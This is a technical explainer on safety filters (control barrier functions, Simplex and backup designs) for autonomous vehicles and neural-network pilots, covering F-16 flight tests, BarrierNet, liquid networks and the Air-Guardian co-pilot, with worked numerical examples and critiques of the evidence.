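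The simulation has to run long enough for the vehicle to reach the backup set. If it covered only 10 s, the vehicle would still be moving at 10 m/s when it ended, and the filter would classify the state as unsafe even though it is safe. This would in effect limit the vehicle to 50 m/s. But a longer prediction is more sensitive to noise and model errors. The computer also checks only a finite number of points on the path, so a violation could in principle fall between them.

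According to Hobbs and colleagues, the backup controller need not be reliable, because the vehicle can follow the last path that passed the check if the controller fails to find a new safe one. Even a neural network can therefore propose backup paths. The backup set still has to be sound, but Gacsi and colleagues find that earlier work typically chose it by physical intuition and didn't always verify that the vehicle would stay in it. They construct the set systematically by starting with a region small enough that the controller never reaches its limits there, proving that the vehicle stays inside, and then enlarging the region by simulation. They tested the method in simulated braking on a road with more grip on one side than the other. The method relies on the driver's steering angle changing slowly.

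The two ways to intervene and the two ways to monitor give four designs.

| | Safe set computed beforehand | Backup simulated in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Needs a safe set and a backup controller. Example: some lane-keeping systems | Needs a backup controller and a small backup set. Example: Auto GCAS |
| Optimising filter | Needs a safe set but no backup controller. Example: the Robotarium | Needs a smooth backup controller, a backup set, and a calculation of how the simulated path shifts with the current state. Example: collision avoidance research on fixed-wing aircraft |

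The tutorial compares all four filters on a smaller version of the wall problem in which the primary controller commands full acceleration. The two Simplex filters behaved almost identically. The two optimising filters also behaved similarly, and kept slightly further from the edge because of α. On a problem this simple, the choice of intervention method affects how the system moves, while the monitoring method mostly affects the designers' work.

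### Flight tests on an F-16 and a satellite

In September 2024, a barrier-function filter flew on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft for what its developers believe was the first time. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes five flights from Edwards Air Force Base by the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 that the US Air Force has modified for experiments. A human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, g-force and position.

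Their filter, called Guardrails, simulates a backup manoeuvre, in this case a level 180-degree turn. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup's command instead of solving an optimisation problem:

u = (1 − λ)u_p + λu_b, with λ = e^(−βh)

λ rises from close to zero far inside the safe set, where the pilot has control, to 1 at the edge, where the backup has control. Blending the two avoids calculating how the whole simulated path shifts with the current state, which takes a lot of computation for something as complicated as an aircraft.

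However, the blend is not a minimal correction, because it depends only on the margin and can change a request that was already safe. In the wall example, setting β to 0.01 per metre gives λ = 0.67. A request for zero acceleration then becomes braking at about 3.4 m/s², close to the optimising filter's result. But a request to brake at 4 m/s², which the optimising filter would leave unchanged, becomes braking at 4.7 m/s².

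The aircraft stayed between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and within its permitted airspace. In one run, the filter banked the jet to 75 degrees to fly along the airspace boundary while the pilot tried to turn into it. During the altitude test, λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes.

The g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the real aircraft responded in a more complicated way than the model. The jet also bobbed when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and the filter activated earlier than it needed to near the floor. The team could have reduced the bobbing by taking more authority from the pilot but chose not to.

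These flights are good evidence that the method works on a real jet with a simplified model, against a pilot who is trying to defeat it. They are weaker evidence of its reliability, since fourteen successes out of fourteen are compatible with a failure rate of up to 19% by the usual 95% bound. The flights also didn't test the filter on an AI pilot, although the VISTA can carry one.

In July 2026, AFRL (2026) announced a flight in which a neural network controlled which way a small satellite pointed, without human help, during a single orbit. The flight also included run time assurance guardrails, but only in "shadow mode", which let engineers see how the guardrails would have responded. The flight therefore provided data on when a safety filter would intervene, but no evidence that its interventions work in orbit.

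In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) pair such guardrails with "watchdogs", which monitor the inside of the network for signs that its performance is about to degrade. They describe a "trust gap" in which people don't trust these systems enough to run the further tests needed to establish trust. Shadow mode is a sensible way to start closing this gap because a faulty filter can do no harm in that mode.

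### What the guarantee assumes

The mathematical guarantee holds no matter what the primary controller requests. But it applies to a model of the vehicle, so it extends to the real vehicle only if four assumptions are close enough to true.

The filter's model of the dynamics must be correct. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the vehicle needs 450 m to stop, so at 400 m it can no longer avoid the wall. A Simplex filter that still assumed 5 m/s² would calculate a margin of 40 m, pass the request for another 0.67 s, and then brake fully but still hit the wall at about 27 m/s. The same kind of error caused the g-force overshoots on the F-16, with milder results. A half-second delay between the command and the brakes taking effect would also use up 30 m of the 40 m margin.

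The filter needs accurate state estimates. If the estimated speed is 60 m/s but the true speed is 62, the margin is only about 16 m. If the speed sensor reads just over 3 m/s too low, the entire margin is gone and the filter doesn't detect it. For a spacecraft approaching a satellite, *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) lists what the clearance has to cover: errors in position and orientation, movement during sensing and computation, imperfect tracking of commands, and braking distance. It also notes that the usual statistical estimate of sensor error doesn't provide the hard bound that a guarantee requires. An enemy who can feed false data to the sensors can deliberately make the state estimates wrong.

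The vehicle must have enough control authority for the filter to work. A filter can keep a vehicle inside the safe set but can't always bring it back from outside. If the vehicle is 350 m from the wall at 60 m/s when the filter starts, h is −10 m and no command can prevent a collision. Hobbs and colleagues still recommend adding a backup for such cases, preferably one that tends to return the vehicle to the safe set after a disturbance.

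Finally, a filter enforces only the rules that someone has written for it. If its only rule concerns the wall, it will not brake for a person standing in front of it. Most filters cover only the vehicle's safety, but a commander may mean more than that by a safe decision. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends the idea by checking whether a high-level command leaves the mission achievable, including whether the vehicle can still reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. For the jet in the valley, a comparable filter might reject a detour that left too little fuel to reach the launcher. Such checks still work only for aims that someone can state precisely enough to compute.

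The filter's own software also has to work, so the tutorial suggests separate monitors for failed or outdated sensor signals and for situations where a sudden manoeuvre would itself be dangerous, such as when two robots are physically joined. Engineers can then verify each part separately by showing that it behaves correctly when its inputs meet stated assumptions.

### Allowing for bounded uncertainty

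Designers can relax the first two assumptions if they can limit the error. Suppose wind and slope may change the vehicle's acceleration by up to 0.5 m/s² in either direction. Full braking then guarantees only 4.5 m/s² of deceleration. The stopping distance from 60 m/s becomes exactly 400 m, so the vehicle has no margin left and must brake fully at once.

A robust control barrier function requires dh/dt ≥ −αh to hold for every disturbance within the stated limits. When the set of possible disturbances has flat sides and corners, the filter needs to check only the corners, which in this example are +0.5 and −0.5 m/s². The safe set must also shrink, to d ≥ v²/9, because at the edge of the old set the margin would keep shrinking under the worst disturbance, even with full braking. Adding the worst case to the old condition without changing h can hide this problem, since the filter would request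 braking at 3.8 m/s², which seems acceptable.

A filter that simulates its backup has to follow a range of possible paths. In *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, van Wijk, Coogan and colleagues (2024) surround the predicted path with a tube that widens with time, and require the entire tube to be safe. After 12 s of braking in the example, the worst case is 36 m beyond the predicted position and still moving at 6 m/s, so it needs another 4 m to stop, which accounts for the 40 m. Van Wijk and colleagues prove that the method keeps the disturbed system safe, and demonstrate it in simulations, including one of a rotating spacecraft.

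Always planning for the worst case requires a large margin, and several newer methods aim to reduce it. The filter in *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) estimates the disturbance during operation and keeps a margin only for the error in that estimate. If such an estimator showed that the vehicle was losing at most 0.2 m/s² of braking, the margin would shrink by 25 m. In *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026) prove safety within the vehicle's control limits when constants in the model are unknown, including how strongly the controls act. Their method would cover brakes of uncertain strength.

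A safety filter must also account for uncertainty about the state. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) addresses estimation error and limited control authority together. Other filters use a probability distribution over possible states. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) reviews these filters and notes that they can be less cautious when the estimates improve. They provide a probability of safety, which is weaker than a guarantee but may be more realistic for a sensor whose errors have no firm limit.

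All the worst-case methods need someone to supply a bound on the disturbance. If the bound is too small, a strong enough gust voids the guarantee. If it is very large, the safe set may shrink until the vehicle can do nothing useful.

### When constraints conflict

Real vehicles have to obey many rules at once, and it can be impossible to satisfy them all even when each is easy to obey alone. Suppose the vehicle in the example carries standing passengers, and a second rule forbids braking harder than 3 m/s². The barrier condition requires braking of at least 3.3 m/s², so no command satisfies both. Under the gentler limit the vehicle needs 600 m to stop, so by 400 m it had long since left the set of states that are safe under both rules.

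When safety rules conflict, one option is to rank them. The Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture, a modular design described in the tutorial, deals with the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence (a boundary it must not cross), the system pulls up, even though it may then break the geofence. An integrated system looks for a manoeuvre that avoids both. It usually finds a better answer, but Hobbs and colleagues say it costs much more and takes much longer to develop. The jet in the valley, caught between a ridge and a radar, may have no manoeuvre that avoids both, in which case the system must still rank the rules.

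Optimising filters can include several barrier conditions in one problem. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-Wing Aircraft With Control Barrier Functions*, designed such a filter to avoid other aircraft and stay inside a geofence, though only in theory and simulation. However, Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025) point out in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* that most theoretical results concern a single constraint. They prove that upper and lower limits on several quantities can be enforced together if the controls can move each quantity independently. Their proof doesn't account for limits on the controls, which cause the problem in the braking example.

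*Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) focuses on those limits. A small drone near one obstacle needs only enough acceleration away from it. Between several obstacles, the drone may need to accelerate in incompatible directions, and a quick calculation can show whether any command meets every requirement. If none does, the filter uses a fallback command that carries no guarantee. Even if a suitable command exists now, there may not be one at the next step. The drone can reduce the problem by flying more slowly or taking obstacles into account earlier.

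Adjusting α does not always make a solution possible. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) proves that for one common type of constraint, with unlimited controls, raising α can't produce a solution where none existed. In *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026), two compatible conditions may become incompatible once the designer adds safety margins to allow for uncertainty.

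Guardrails avoids some of these difficulties by combining all its limits into one, taking the smallest margin at each moment, and relying on a single backup manoeuvre that respects them all. For example, a level turn keeps an aircraft away from the geofence, the floor and the ceiling at once. This is elegant when such a manoeuvre exists, but if every available manoeuvre breaks some rule, combining the margins only shows that the safe set is empty.

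### When to leave the filter out

A filter adds cost, complexity and testing, as well as components that can fail and software that an attacker can target. Hobbs and colleagues therefore advise against using one if a simple controller can do the job, if ordinary simulation and testing give enough confidence, or if engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively. They add that a filter may be an unnecessary complication when neither safety nor the mission depends on the system.

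The case for a filter is strongest when failure would be serious, only a complex or learned controller can perform the task, and engineers cannot certify that controller through testing or analysis. An AI pilot for air combat meets all three conditions, whereas an autopilot that only has to hold 10,000 feet can use a simple controller that engineers can test directly.

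## Can a neural network be built to stay within bounds and cope with surprises?

A safety filter added after training does not change the network, which is convenient for the engineers who check the filter. But the network was trained to fly an aircraft that carried out every command, and the filter changes some of those commands. Daniela Rus's group at MIT has tried putting the filter inside the network, so that training takes its corrections into account. The Air Force's AI Accelerator funded part of the work.

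A network that learned to fly in a wood may fail over a car park. No filter can repair this weakness, and a filter that relies on the same network to locate obstacles will fail too. The group has also developed "liquid" networks in an attempt to handle unfamiliar scenes.

### Constraints that need a higher-order barrier

The barrier condition worked in the wall example because the margin h included the stopping distance. If h were just the distance d, the commanded acceleration u would appear only after differentiating h twice. Engineers call this a constraint of relative degree two. Position limits are often of this kind because motors and brakes change position only by changing speed.

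A higher-order barrier function deals with this in stages:

ψ₀ = d

ψ₁ = dψ₀/dt + p₁ψ₀ = −v + p₁d

ψ₂ = dψ₁/dt + p₂ψ₁ = −u − (p₁ + p₂)v + p₁p₂d

Here p₁ and p₂ are positive numbers that do the job α did before. If every command keeps ψ₂ at zero or above, then ψ₁ can't fall below zero, and so neither can ψ₀, provided that both start above it. The rule for the command is therefore

u ≤ p₁p₂d − (p₁ + p₂)v

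At 600 m and 60 m/s, with both p's at 0.2 per second, the acceleration limit is zero, so the vehicle may hold its speed but not accelerate. If the primary controller keeps commanding more speed, the required braking peaks at about 4.4 m/s² after five seconds. With both p's at 0.15, the vehicle would have to brake at 4.5 m/s² immediately, and with both at 0.3, the rule would not yet restrict it.

The recipe doesn't account for the limits of the brakes. At 400 m from the wall, p values of 0.2 require braking at 8 m/s². This vehicle can brake at no more than 5 m/s², yet that would stop it 40 m short of the wall. Fixed p's can therefore be far too cautious, and values that a designer tunes by hand for one situation may be wrong for the next.

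### An optimisation as the last layer

Xiao, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *BarrierNet*, let the network choose the p's. The earlier layers take in an observation z, such as the positions and speeds of the vehicle and an obstacle, and produce a suggested command f(z) together with p₁(z) and p₂(z). The last layer combines the p's with the known equations of motion to form the barrier condition. It then solves

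minimise (u − f(z))², subject to ψ₂ ≥ 0 and u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max

and its solution is the network's output. This is the optimising filter of the previous section, except that it is now part of the network and the network sets its caution.

The network learns by copying an expert controller that runs offline. Training requires calculating how the output error changes with each adjustable number. An optimisation has no simple formula to differentiate, but the solution of a quadratic program satisfies a known set of equations, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. Differentiating these equations gives a linear system that a computer can solve.

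In the wall example, when the suggestion f is below the limit, it passes unchanged, so training adjusts f. When f is above the limit, the output equals the limit, so training adjusts only the p's. At 600 m, raising p₁ from 0.20 to 0.21 lifts the limit from zero to 0.6 m/s². If the expert accelerated gently at that point, training will raise the p's, and if the expert was already braking, it will lower them. Over many examples, the network learns to set high p's in surroundings where the expert drove boldly and low p's where the expert held back.

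The guarantee still holds because any positive p's give a valid barrier, as long as they don't jump abruptly when the input changes slightly. (The theorem requires them to be Lipschitz continuous, which a smooth function such as a sigmoid can ensure.) Training only chooses among valid barriers, so in theory a badly trained BarrierNet may drive poorly but will still be safe.

The theorem still makes the same assumptions as any barrier guarantee, including a correct model and an accurate state. In practice, the layer also solves its problem only at intervals and holds the command fixed in between, so the vehicle can cross the safety boundary before the next solution. Xiao and colleagues list this "inter-sampling effect" as a limitation, along with the need to fix the number of constraints before training. In their robot experiments, they also used an approximation that set the term for p₁'s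 rate of change to zero.

### Merging traffic and avoiding obstacles

Xiao and colleagues tested BarrierNet in three simulations. In one, cars from two single-lane roads merge, and the goal is to save time and energy while keeping each car at least 1.8 seconds behind the one in front. An optimal controller took 30 seconds to compute a solution. BarrierNet took under a hundredth of a second and came close to the same result, as did an ordinary network with no barrier layer.

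They trained ten copies of each network on each of two experts. The first, the optimal controller, drives exactly on the 1.8-second limit from about the sixth second onwards. BarrierNets trained on it sometimes dipped slightly below the limit between updates, then stayed close to it. The second expert kept a little more distance, and all ten BarrierNets trained on it remained safe. Ordinary networks broke the limit with either expert. Even in this simple problem, the guarantee held fully only when the training examples stayed away from the limit.

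The second simulation sent a wheeled robot around a circular obstacle of radius 6 m, after training on 100 expert trajectories. An ordinary network hit the obstacle. A network with a barrier layer whose caution was fixed avoided it but swung much wider than the expert, and BarrierNet avoided it while staying close to the expert's path. When the team enlarged the obstacle after training, both barrier networks adapted and the ordinary one drove the same path as before. This comparison is a bit unfair, because the barrier layers had the new radius in their constraint, while the ordinary network received only the robot's state and destination and so could not detect the change.

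In the three-dimensional simulation, BarrierNet again avoided the obstacle, a rounded cube, and the ordinary network did not. However, BarrierNet followed the expert's commands less accurately than before. All three simulations gave the barrier layer the vehicle's true state and the obstacle's true position, information that a camera does not provide.

### Driving by camera

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2022) removed that advantage in *Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Their network has to estimate the car's speed, steering angle, heading and position in the lane from a front-facing camera image, along with the distance to a parked car and how far to one side it is. These estimates go into the barrier layer. The team trained the network on about 400,000 images, generated in a simulator from roughly two hours of real driving.

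| Network | Crash rate | Smallest clearance |
|---|---|---|
| No barrier layer | 53% | 0.43 m |
| Barrier layer, camera estimates | 28% | 0.55 m |
| Barrier layer, true obstacle data | 3% | 0.61 m |

The layer roughly halved the crashes, and perfect information about the parked car would have prevented most of the rest. Errors in the parked car's estimated sideways position were the most damaging, because a large one can place it on the wrong side and make the layer steer towards it. Xiao and colleagues attribute the last 3% to differences between the model and the simulated car, and to the gaps between updates.

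They also had to work around the limitations mentioned above. To keep the number of constraints fixed, they cover each obstacle with a large disk that the car must stay out of. When there are too few obstacles, they place the spare disks beside the road, where they help keep the car in its lane. The barrier condition can conflict with the limits on steering and braking, so they drop those limits during training and restore them afterwards. An unfamiliar image may still leave the optimisation without a solution.

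The team then drove a full-size Lexus on a snow-covered test road, mostly with virtual obstacles. In the runs they present, the barrier layer gave the car more clearance and corrected one suggested action that would have made it hit the car in front. They report no crash rate for the road, so these runs show little more than that the system works outside a simulator.

### Controls that enter non-linearly

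BarrierNet's optimisation is quick because the barrier condition is linear in the command. For many vehicles the condition is nonlinear, and the resulting problem is slow to solve. A car's rate of turn, for instance, depends on the tangent of the steering angle.

In *Safe Neural Control for Non-Affine Control Systems with Differentiable Control Barrier Functions*, Xiao, Allen and Rus (2023) get round this by choosing how fast the command changes instead of the command itself. Differentiating the barrier condition once more brings in the rate of change of the steering angle, which always enters linearly because of the chain rule. A network outputs a rate, a barrier layer corrects it, and the software adds up the corrected rates over time to get the steering angle. The proof still holds if the first command satisfies the original condition.

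They simulated 100 motorway overtakes with heavy noise in the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Their safety measure is negative when the car enters a disk around the vehicle it is passing. The worst value was −51.6 for the network without a barrier layer and 0.7 with one. For a conventional optimising planner it was 4.8, but the planner took 1.2 seconds per step, compared with at most 0.04 seconds for the barrier network. The noise affected only the lidar readings, and the barrier layer received the vehicle's state as a separate input, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of errors in that state.

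### ABNet and the limits of a proof

A single barrier layer can also produce jerky commands when its input is noisy. *ABNet* (Xiao, Wang and Rus, 2024) runs several barrier layers, or "heads", in parallel and outputs a weighted average of their commands. Each head can focus on a different part of the image, such as the left or right edge of the lane.

The average of safe commands can be unsafe. A vehicle can safely pass a tree on the left or on the right, but averaging the two commands can steer it into the tree. ABNet avoids this by making all the heads share the same earlier barrier stages (ψ₁ in the wall example) and differ only in the last p. Each head's command then satisfies a linear condition on the same quantity, so a weighted average of the commands satisfies the averaged condition. If one head limits acceleration to at most −2 m/s² and another to at most −4 m/s², an equal mixture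 of their outputs is at most −3 m/s², the limit for the average of their last p's.

The team compared the designs on 100 simulated drives past a parked car and then added random noise of up to half the image's magnitude.

| Network | Crashed | Got past | Crashed with noise | Got past with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No barrier layer | 6% | 94% | 31% | 69% |
| Barrier layer, fixed caution | 4% | 39% | 1% | 37% |
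| BarrierNet | 3% | 33% | 23% | 37% |
| ABNet, ten heads | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Every network here except the first has a safety proof, but BarrierNet still crashed in 23% of noisy runs. In most of its other failures, it braked and got stuck in front of the obstacle. Xiao and colleagues blame badly learned p's, which made the gaps between updates matter more. Fixed caution did not have this problem, so in this test the feature meant to improve BarrierNet made it more dangerous.

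ABNet's results are much better, but its proof is of the same kind and rests on the same assumptions, so the proof can't explain the difference. The evidence for ABNet's safety in this task is its hundred runs without a crash, which are consistent with a crash rate of up to 3% at 95% confidence.

### Training with the filter switched on

An ordinary optimising filter doesn't consider where its corrections lead. In *Differentiable Safe Controller Design through Control Barrier Functions*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) at the University of Pennsylvania examined whether building the filter into the network is worth the effort. They compared a network that was given a filter after training with two that had a safety layer from the start. One layer moves an unsafe command to the nearest safe one, as BarrierNet's does, but with a fixed barrier. The other, a "gauge map", stretches or shrinks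 the network's whole range of outputs to fit the set of safe commands, so that outputs don't pile up at the edge of that set.

The experiments used two simulated tasks. In the cruise control task, a car with a target speed of 30 m/s follows another travelling at 16 m/s. In the other task, two aircraft start close together on a collision course and must pass each other. A lower cost means better performance.

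| Controller | Safe? | Cruise control cost | Aircraft cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | No | 640 | 712 |
| Network, filter added after training | Yes | 818 | 2,558 |
| Network trained with nearest-command layer | Yes | 258 | 1,901 |
| Network trained with gauge map | Yes | 271 | 2,158 |
| Conventional optimising planner | Yes | 269 | 1,347 |

Compared with adding a filter later, training with the nearest-command layer cut the penalty score by about two thirds in the car task and a quarter in the aircraft task. But training was slower, with each pass through the data taking 133 seconds instead of 0.24 in the aircraft task. The planner performed best of the safe controllers in that task, but it needed 44 seconds of computing, compared with about one second for the three safe networks. These are averages over only five starting positions, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy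 than its size.

Training with the filter on should also help in reinforcement learning, where other researchers have used the same nearest-command layer. Like a reinforcement learner, Yang and colleagues' network was trained against a numerical score, but they had a known model of the vehicle and could calculate which changes would help. A reinforcement learner has to find them by trial and error. In both cases, the score reflects what the vehicle actually did, including the filter's corrections, so training steers the network away from commands that the filter would turn into clumsy ones.

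The filter also keeps the learner from crashing while it explores, which matters if training uses real aircraft. But a learner shielded from the results of its unsafe requests gets little training signal to stop making them, and may depend on the filter permanently. Designers can discourage this by reducing the reward whenever the filter intervenes, and can check for it by switching the filter off in simulation after training. Yang and colleagues' comparison does not include that check.

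Certifiers would also consider a built-in layer a weaker safeguard. Under the US system safety standard, multiple safeguards earn credit only if they are truly independent, and a layer is hardly independent when the network it restrains determines how cautious it is. The layer also changes whenever the network is retrained, while a separate filter does not. It is probably best to train with a filter in the loop and then fly with a separate, fixed filter outside the network, even though the outer filter will sometimes be more cautious than necessary.

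### How liquid networks work

None of this helps a network recognise a scene it has never met. Liquid networks are recurrent, meaning that they carry a memory from one camera frame to the next. What sets them apart is that the input changes how quickly each artificial neuron's memory fades. The state x of a neuron in a liquid time-constant network follows

dx/dt = −[1/τ + f(x, I)]·x + f(x, I)·A

where I is the input, τ is a fixed time constant, A is a learned constant and f is a small learned function. Suppose τ is one second. When f is zero, the neuron's state decays towards zero over about a second. When f rises to 4 per second, the state moves towards 0.8A in about a fifth of a second. The same neuron can therefore hold a memory in a steady scene and replace it quickly when something changes.

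A computer has to solve this equation in many small steps, which is slow. The closed-form continuous-time network (CfC) replaces it with an approximate solution that needs no stepping:

x(t) = σ(−f·t)·g + [1 − σ(−f·t)]·h

The functions f, g and h are learned functions of the state and input, and t is the elapsed time. The function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) lies between 0 and 1 and acts as a gate. At t = 0 the output is an equal mixture of g and h, and if f is positive, the output moves towards h as time passes. If f is 2 per second, the weight of g is 45% after a tenth of a second and 12% after one second. Because the formula includes elapsed time, the network can account for frames that arrive late or irregularly, whereas an ordinary recurrent network treats every step as equally long.

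Both kinds are small. Rus's group often wires them sparsely in four layers, a pattern taken from the nervous system of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. The group calls a network wired this way and built from the original equation a neural circuit policy. Yin and colleagues' co-pilot uses a CfC network and takes over when its attention differs from the pilot's.

### The drone flights

The main evidence that such networks cope with new surroundings is *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*, published in *Science Robotics* in April 2023. Chahine, Hasani and colleagues trained six kinds of recurrent network to fly a four-rotor drone to a target about 10 m away, using only its camera. A human pilot had flown the training runs in a wood, among five targets, in summer, autumn and winter.

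The team cut these flights into single approaches and varied the brightness, contrast and colour. They also made artificial approaches by zooming in on a target in a still picture, which enlarged the training set more than two and a half times. All six networks had the same type of image-processing layers but differed in the recurrent part that followed.

The test target was a red camping chair. A flight succeeded if the drone came within 2 m of the chair and kept it in the middle of the camera image for ten seconds. Each network controlled the drone for 40 flights in each of four places: the original wood, another spot nearby, a campus lawn surrounded by buildings, and a brick patio with other chairs as decoys, some of them also red.

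| Network | Training wood | Nearby wood | Lawn | Patio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC (liquid) | 85% | 95% | 90% | 67.5% |
| Neural circuit policy (liquid) | 100% | 95% | 57.5% | 52.5% |
| LSTM | 82.5% | 92.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| ODE-RNN | 62.5% | 82.5% | 17.5% | 25% |
| GRU-ODE | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| Temporal convolutional network | 7.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a standard design with learned gates on its memory, was the strongest rival. It did about as well as the CfC in the woods but fell far behind on the lawn and patio, and gaps this large over 40 flights are unlikely to be luck. The LSTM still beat the other liquid design on the lawn, so the result supports the CfC rather than Chahine and colleagues' broader claim that this level of robustness is exclusive to liquid networks. The changed scenery is a better test than the changed seasons,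 because the training flights already covered three seasons.

Other tests mostly gave similar results. Starting from 20 m, twice the training distance, the CfC succeeded in nine flights out of ten and the LSTM in none. At 30 m, the CfC succeeded in two out of ten. On a course of three chairs with decoys, the CfC completed 14 runs of 20, more than twice as many as the LSTM. The CfC also followed a moving chair for longer than the LSTM did, though on a windy, sunlit sports field the liquid networks followed it only slightly further. When a curtain hid half the chair, the CfC's success rate fell by about 30%, while the other liquid network's did not fall.

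### Do these networks learn causes?

Chahine and colleagues attribute the results to liquid networks' ability to capture cause and effect. In their account, the task determines how the drone moves, and the movement determines what the camera shows. A network that has learned this should fly towards the chair because the task requires it, and should ignore trees that happened to be there in training.

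The argument rests partly on a mathematical proof from earlier work by the same group. If f is bounded, increasing and sufficiently smooth, the liquid equation reduces to a dynamic causal model, which has separate terms for a system's internal workings and for outside interventions. The proof shows that the equation can represent causes, but not that training on a few flights finds the right ones. It also concerns the original equation, while the network that flew best was the CfC, which approximates it.

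In experiments, attention maps showed that the liquid networks' image layers focused on the chair from the start of the flight, more than the other networks' layers did. But varying the training images improved the maps of all the networks. In some flights the LSTM's map picked out the chair while the drone flew away from it, so a good attention map doesn't guarantee correct behaviour.

Moving the chair to new backgrounds and adding decoys comes closer to a causal test, because it changes the surroundings while the task stays the same. The CfC did best, but it fell from 95% near the training site to 67.5% on the patio. The drop should have been small if the CfC had fully separated the chair from its background, so the experiments support only the weaker claim that it relies less on irrelevant scenery than the other networks do. The reason is unclear, but it may be the CfC's size, since a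 compact network has less room to memorise scenery. A fair test would compare liquid and ordinary networks with equal numbers of adjustable parameters on flights that change one feature at a time.

### Proofs about commands and measured success rates

A result such as 67.5% is also a different kind of evidence from BarrierNet's theorem, which covers every command in every place, including untested places, as long as its assumptions hold. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the vehicle will make progress, so a BarrierNet that stops in front of every obstacle still satisfies it.

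The patio flights tested the whole system in real glare and wind, so their result doesn't depend on a list of assumptions. But with 27 successes in 40 flights, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 80%, and that range applies only to similar flights. The trials also don't establish any limit on what the drone does when a flight fails. Engineers could put a liquid network in front of a barrier layer. The proof would then hold whenever the network's estimate of the obstacle was good enough, but only trials could show how often that is. In the camera-driving experiment, the estimate was too often inadequate, and there were crashes in 28% of runs.

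### Work in 2025 and 2026

Recent barrier research has mostly addressed these assumptions with methods outside the network. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, for example, accounts for estimation error and limited controls, which the proofs for BarrierNet and ABNet do not cover. The original BarrierNet therefore looks more like a useful training method than a finished safeguard.

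Quach, Chahine and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*, moved the training of liquid networks into a simulator. The simulator combined a model of how the drone flies with Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a real scene from photographs as a cloud of coloured blobs that a computer can display from any angle. They then flew the trained networks on a real drone. Their CfC networks had 34 liquid neurons, while the LSTM they used for comparison was about 25 times larger. They also trained CfC versions at three and nine frames a second, and another with varied time steps, to see how much the timing of the data matters.

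Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) focus mainly on timing in *LNN-Fly*, which uses a CfC-type network to steer a drone around obstacles by lidar. Onboard computers often deliver updates late, and a stale memory near a wall can cause a crash. At each update, the network keeps a fraction e^(−(ω+λ)Δt) of its old memory, where Δt is the time since the last update and ω and λ are learned rates. If the rates add up to 5 per second, the network keeps 85% after a thirtieth of a second and 61% after a tenth. The forgetting rate λ depends on the lidar input. In their example, it stays low while the drone rounds a large obstacle and jumps once the drone is clear.

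The team trained the network in a very simple simulator with deliberate delays and noise, then flew it on a real drone without further training. It succeeded in all 20 indoor flights at various update rates, and also flew in a forest. Twenty successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, but because they come from a different laboratory with a different sensor, the earlier results are less likely to have depended on one team's methods. Huang and colleagues also use a barrier-like term, but only as a training penalty. This makes the network less likely to fly close to obstacles, whereas a barrier layer would block unsafe commands in flight.

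*Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization* (2025), which compares liquid and ordinary recurrent networks, is more cautious. It describes scaling liquid networks to very large datasets as an unsolved problem and says that researchers still need to stress-test them in rapidly changing surroundings. A battlefield would be an extreme example.

The newest work, *LiquidMPPI* (November 2026), uses a liquid network differently, as a compact model of how a drone moves. A planner uses this model to simulate many possible command sequences before choosing one. The network has not yet been trained on real flight data or tested against outside disturbances. Barrier filters also need a model of the vehicle, and a network like this could in principle serve as one. The filter would then need a firm limit on the network's error in every state the drone might reach, which good average accuracy does not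 provide.

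## How does Air-Guardian decide when to take over, and what did its trials show?

The safety filters described so far monitor the vehicle and its commands, while Air-Guardian also monitors where the pilot looks. Yin and colleagues designed it this way because a filter needs facts such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which an aircraft navigating by camera may not have. They also reasoned that a pilot's attention may wander well before any command becomes dangerous, so a guardian that detects this could act earlier.

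### Comparing two attention maps

The guardian learned from the best flights in a few hours of expert recordings. Its image-processing layers feed a CfC network, which outputs flight commands.

An algorithm called VisualBackProp produces the guardian's attention map. For each pixel, it multiplies the activations along each path through the network from that pixel to the output, adds up these products, and multiplies the total by the pixel's own value. Pixels that feed strongly active parts of the network therefore score highly. An eye tracker records where on the same image the pilot is looking.

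The software reduces the guardian's map to a single point, its weighted centre:

centre = Σwᵢxᵢ / Σwᵢ

Here xᵢ is the position of pixel i and wᵢ is its score. The guardian takes over if the distance between this centre and the pilot's gaze exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the image is 200 pixels wide and 100 high, and the map has three bright patches. A waypoint at (150, 40) has a weight of 6, a canyon wall at (180, 60) has a weight of 3, and a rock at (30, 70) has a weight of 1. The coordinates of the centre are

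x = (6×150 + 3×180 + 1×30)/10 = 147

y = (6×40 + 3×60 + 1×70)/10 = 49

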